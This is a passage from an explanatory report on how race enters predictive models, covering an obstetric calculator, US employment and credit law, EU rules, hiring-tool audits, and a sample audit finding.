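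| Reason for the caesarean | Neither Black nor Hispanic | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to recur | 75.0% | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| May recur | 61.4% | 44.8% | 44.6% |

These differences could affect care. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists says in its guidance that women with at least a 60% to 70% chance of success face no more risk of serious complications from attempting labor than from a planned caesarean. In the second row, race alone puts Black and Hispanic women below that range.

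These race terms came from the data, not from an effort to achieve parity. The argument for keeping them was that they made the estimates more accurate, and an overestimate could lead a woman into a long labor that ends in an emergency operation. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, objected that the calculator could steer Black and Hispanic women toward unnecessary surgery. They pointed out that it left out marital status and insurance type, which also predicted success in the original study. The outcome also depends on when doctors decide to stop labor and operate, so the race terms may partly measure differences in care.

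In 2021, Grobman and colleagues published a replacement model that omits race and ethnicity, fitted to records of 11,687 women. It uses age, height, weight, obstetric history, the reason for the earlier caesarean and treated chronic hypertension. Its AUC was 0.75, about the same as the old model's, and its predictions matched the observed rates closely overall.

This is good evidence that the calculator did not need race to rank patients well. It is weaker evidence that its estimates are accurate for each group. Two models can have the same AUC even if one overestimates every Black patient's chances, and good overall calibration can hide opposite errors in different groups. The new model also added hypertension, which is more common among Black women in the United States. Hypertension has a plausible medical role, but an auditor should still check whether its weight changes when race is added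 back to the model.

### American employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act makes it unlawful to "adjust the scores of" candidates, "use different cutoff scores" or "otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race (U.S. Code, 2011). In *Title VII*, Blakely (2015) traces how Congress moved from an earlier provision on ability tests to this ban.

The ban describes both forms of this mitigation. If x is a hiring test, a race coefficient of −0.5 adjusts the scores and separate thresholds are different cutoffs, so rewriting one as the other would not avoid the ban. It is less clear how the ban applies to a race-blind model trained to meet a parity constraint, or whether every hiring algorithm counts as a "test".

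The Supreme Court drew a related distinction in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It ruled against a city that had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because of its racial results, but left room for employers to consider fairness when they design a test. Lipton and colleagues note that hiding race from the finished model fits this ruling fairly well. Open use of race, which they consider the better method, therefore carries more legal risk.

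Title VII's second part, disparate impact, covers neutral practices that harm one group disproportionately without enough justification. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal employment guidelines are unconstitutional because they base liability on effects alone and push employers toward race-based decisions. In its view, disparate-impact law should reach only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

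The compensation formula partly supports this worry. If an employer responds to a gap by training a model under parity with race as an input, the model will usually have a weight on race. But disparate-impact law does not require equal rates. An employer can also show that a test is job-related or replace it with one that has a smaller gap.

The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders quickly criticized the opinion as a risk to employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) rescinded two old guidance documents on June 30, 2026, and its affirmative action guidelines on July 6. Seyfarth describes two plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, one for their record-keeping requirements and one for the rest.

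Congress has not changed the statute. As Ogletree Deakins (2026) explains, private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and withdrawing the guidelines would remove a safe harbor for employers who validate their tests. The National Law Review makes the same point about the EEOC's guidance on hiring algorithms, which is no longer on the agency's website. That guidance would not have settled whether a race coefficient is legal, because the EEOC expressly excluded intentional discrimination from it.

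### American credit law

Credit rules changed more sharply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers the main federal law on discrimination in lending. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact, on the ground that the statute has no language about effects. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Some argued that disparate impact matters especially for automated models, where intent is hard to prove.

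The official commentary allows a qualifying credit-scoring system to use age under certain conditions, but "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable". A lender therefore can't defend a race coefficient by showing that it produced equal approval rates.

Proxies are harder to judge. The rule permits neutral criteria unless they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. For example, the irrelevant feature z gets a weight of −0.4 under a parity constraint. The lender chose the constraint to help group 0, and z has a weight only because it predicts race. A regulator could plausibly call that an intentional proxy, although the rule does not specify whether a training constraint is enough to show intent.

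The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programs they design for disadvantaged groups. Previously, they could use a shared characteristic such as race for this.

Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also left courts to decide whether statistical gaps alone can prove intentional discrimination. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, an online summary, adds that a separate rule ended the use of detailed race and ethnicity categories in small-business lending data, which will make some future audits coarser.

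The new rule may not last, because the National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to overturn it (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not seek a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and that the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. Mortgage lenders also have to consider the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has recognized disparate-impact claims. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that the new rule leaves that liability in place.

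### Whether parity-trained networks are unlawful

The hardest legal cases involve models that have no race input but behave as if they did. Lohaus and colleagues argue that many networks trained for demographic parity are probably unlawful in American employment, education and housing. Their argument has three steps:

1. Treating people differently by inferred race can be intentional discrimination, just as treating them differently by recorded race can.
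2. A two-headed network that guesses each person's group and adjusts the score accordingly does this openly.
3. An ordinary parity-trained network makes nearly the same decisions. Courts can infer discrimination from systematic behavior, so they should treat the two alike.

For the first step, they cite *Hunt v. Cromartie* (1999), which concerned whether a state had used location as a stand-in for race when it drew an electoral district. They describe the plaintiffs as having proved this, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for trial because the motive was in dispute, and in 2001 it ruled for the state. The case supports the view that a proxy can be unlawful, but it shows how difficult intent is to prove.

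The third step depends on whether people with similar scores from the unconstrained model are "similarly situated", the legal term for people whom an employer should treat alike. If that model learned from biased outcomes, equal scores may not mean equal merit, so the adjustment may not treat similar people differently. Lohaus and colleagues recognize this possible defense but expect it to work only in narrow circumstances. It seems more promising for a model trained on past managers' ratings than for one trained on accurate sales figures.

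Legal scholars disagree about whether fairness constraints are lawful. Lohaus and colleagues cite Kroll and co-authors, who consider it safer to build fairness into the original design than to change scores later, and Bent, who argues that combining racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently. Lohaus and colleagues take a position between the two. They reject a blanket rule, think many constraints on error rates may be lawful, and call for legal reform to allow more mitigation.

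The argument is weaker for loan or job records because they reveal race less clearly than photographs reveal sex. It is unnecessary for a logistic regression with a race column, since anyone with the weights can see that the model uses race.

### European rules

European law gives institutions somewhat more room to correct indirect discrimination. Article 5 of the Racial Equality Directive (2000) allows member states to adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. A company usually needs a basis in national law to rely on Article 5.

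The limits come mainly from sex discrimination cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected automatic priority for equally qualified women. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted priority for women in a tie if the employer also considered each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favor a less qualified candidate. If courts apply the same reasoning to race, an automatic race coefficient of −0.5 would be hard to defend, because it can put a person with a lower x ahead of one with a higher x and allows no individual review.

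Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act (2024) lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, including data on racial or ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias.

This permission fits an audit or a reweighing step much better than it fits separate thresholds, which require every new applicant's race. The permission is also not a defense to a discrimination claim. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed widening it and delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so auditors should check the current consolidated text.

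### What selection-rate audits miss

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates each group's selection-rate ratio, which the city calls an impact ratio. For tools that produce scores, the auditor instead uses the "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law covers race, sex and combinations of the two, which helps find gaps that separate totals would hide. It sets no minimum ratio and does not require the auditor to examine the tool's weights.

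The two-group example gives these results, with the flip test added for comparison:

| System | Selection-rate ratio | Scoring-rate ratio | Decisions that change with recorded race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.69 | 0.62 | 4% |
| Race coefficient of −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 18% |
| Separate thresholds, original scores | 1.00 | 0.62 | 18% |
| No race input, weight of −0.4 on z | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

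An audit of selection rates gives the last three systems the same perfect result. An audit of scoring rates gives different results for the second and third, although they make the same decision about every applicant. A developer could therefore improve the published ratio from 0.62 to 1.00 by moving the race adjustment from the thresholds to the score.

Equal selection rates can also reduce later scrutiny. Under federal guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016), employers do not have to conduct validity studies of a selection procedure that has no adverse impact. A parity constraint removes the adverse impact, so possibly nobody will check whether the new weights still predict job performance.

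Selection rates remain useful evidence. Ogletree Deakins notes that adverse-impact analysis measures outcomes and is not itself a legal theory, and that data can also help prove intentional discrimination. Selection rates are more informative when the auditor reports them alongside the model's weights.

### What an audit should record

An audit of a mitigated model should let another person reproduce the result and judge the developer's reasons. It should record:

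1. The decision, the place and the date, with the laws that applied then.
2. The complete decision rule, including constants, thresholds, interactions and, for a mixture, each model's probability.
3. The parity criterion, the mitigation method and the outcome that counted as selection.
4. The source of the data, what the outcome actually measures, and whether race was recorded or estimated.
5. Every weight before and after mitigation, with the coding of race, the scaling of the inputs and an interval for the change in the race coefficient.
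6. The race coefficient that the decisions imply once thresholds are included.
7. Selection rates, error rates and calibration for each group, before and after, so that readers can tell whether one group gained or the other lost.
8. The results of the flip test by group and direction, the share of same-group pairs that changed order, and a description of the people whose decisions changed.
9. Features whose weights grew under mitigation without improving predictions.
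10. The accuracy of alternative models under the same constraint, including one with a race coefficient of zero.
11. The developer's justification and the evidence for it, separate from the auditor's measurements.
12. Any information the developer refused to provide or no longer had.

The eleventh item needs particular care because different claims about the adjustment need different evidence. The claim that it corrects for biased records needs evidence from outside the model. The auditor can test the claim that it was necessary for parity by fitting the alternatives.

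### A sample finding

Suppose an employer uses the two-group model to decide whom to interview, and x is an applicant's score on a work test. A short finding might read as follows, though in a real audit each estimate would also need an interval.

> The system invites an applicant when x − 0.5A + 0.3 is above zero, where x is the test score and A is the recorded race (0 or 1). It therefore uses race directly, and being in group 1 has the same effect as scoring half a point lower on the test. Switching only the recorded race changes 18% of decisions, and every change favors group 0. Before mitigation, the score was x + 0.1A. Mitigation raised the invitation rate in group 0 from 50.0% to 61.8% and lowered it in group 1 from 72.6% to 61.8%, which moved the selection-rate ratio from 0.69 to 1.00. Applicants in group 1 with test scores between −0.1 and 0.2 lost an invitation, and applicants in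 group 0 with test scores between −0.3 and 0 gained one. The order of applicants within each group did not change. Expected accuracy, measured against recorded job performance, fell by about 0.8 percentage points. Because the test score is the only other input, a model without a race term could reach parity only by ignoring the test. The employer says that the adjustment corrects for bias in the test, but provided no evidence of bias in either the test or the performance records. These results do not establish whether the adjustment is justified. Because the system adjusts test scores by race, the employer should get legal advice on Title VII before using it again.
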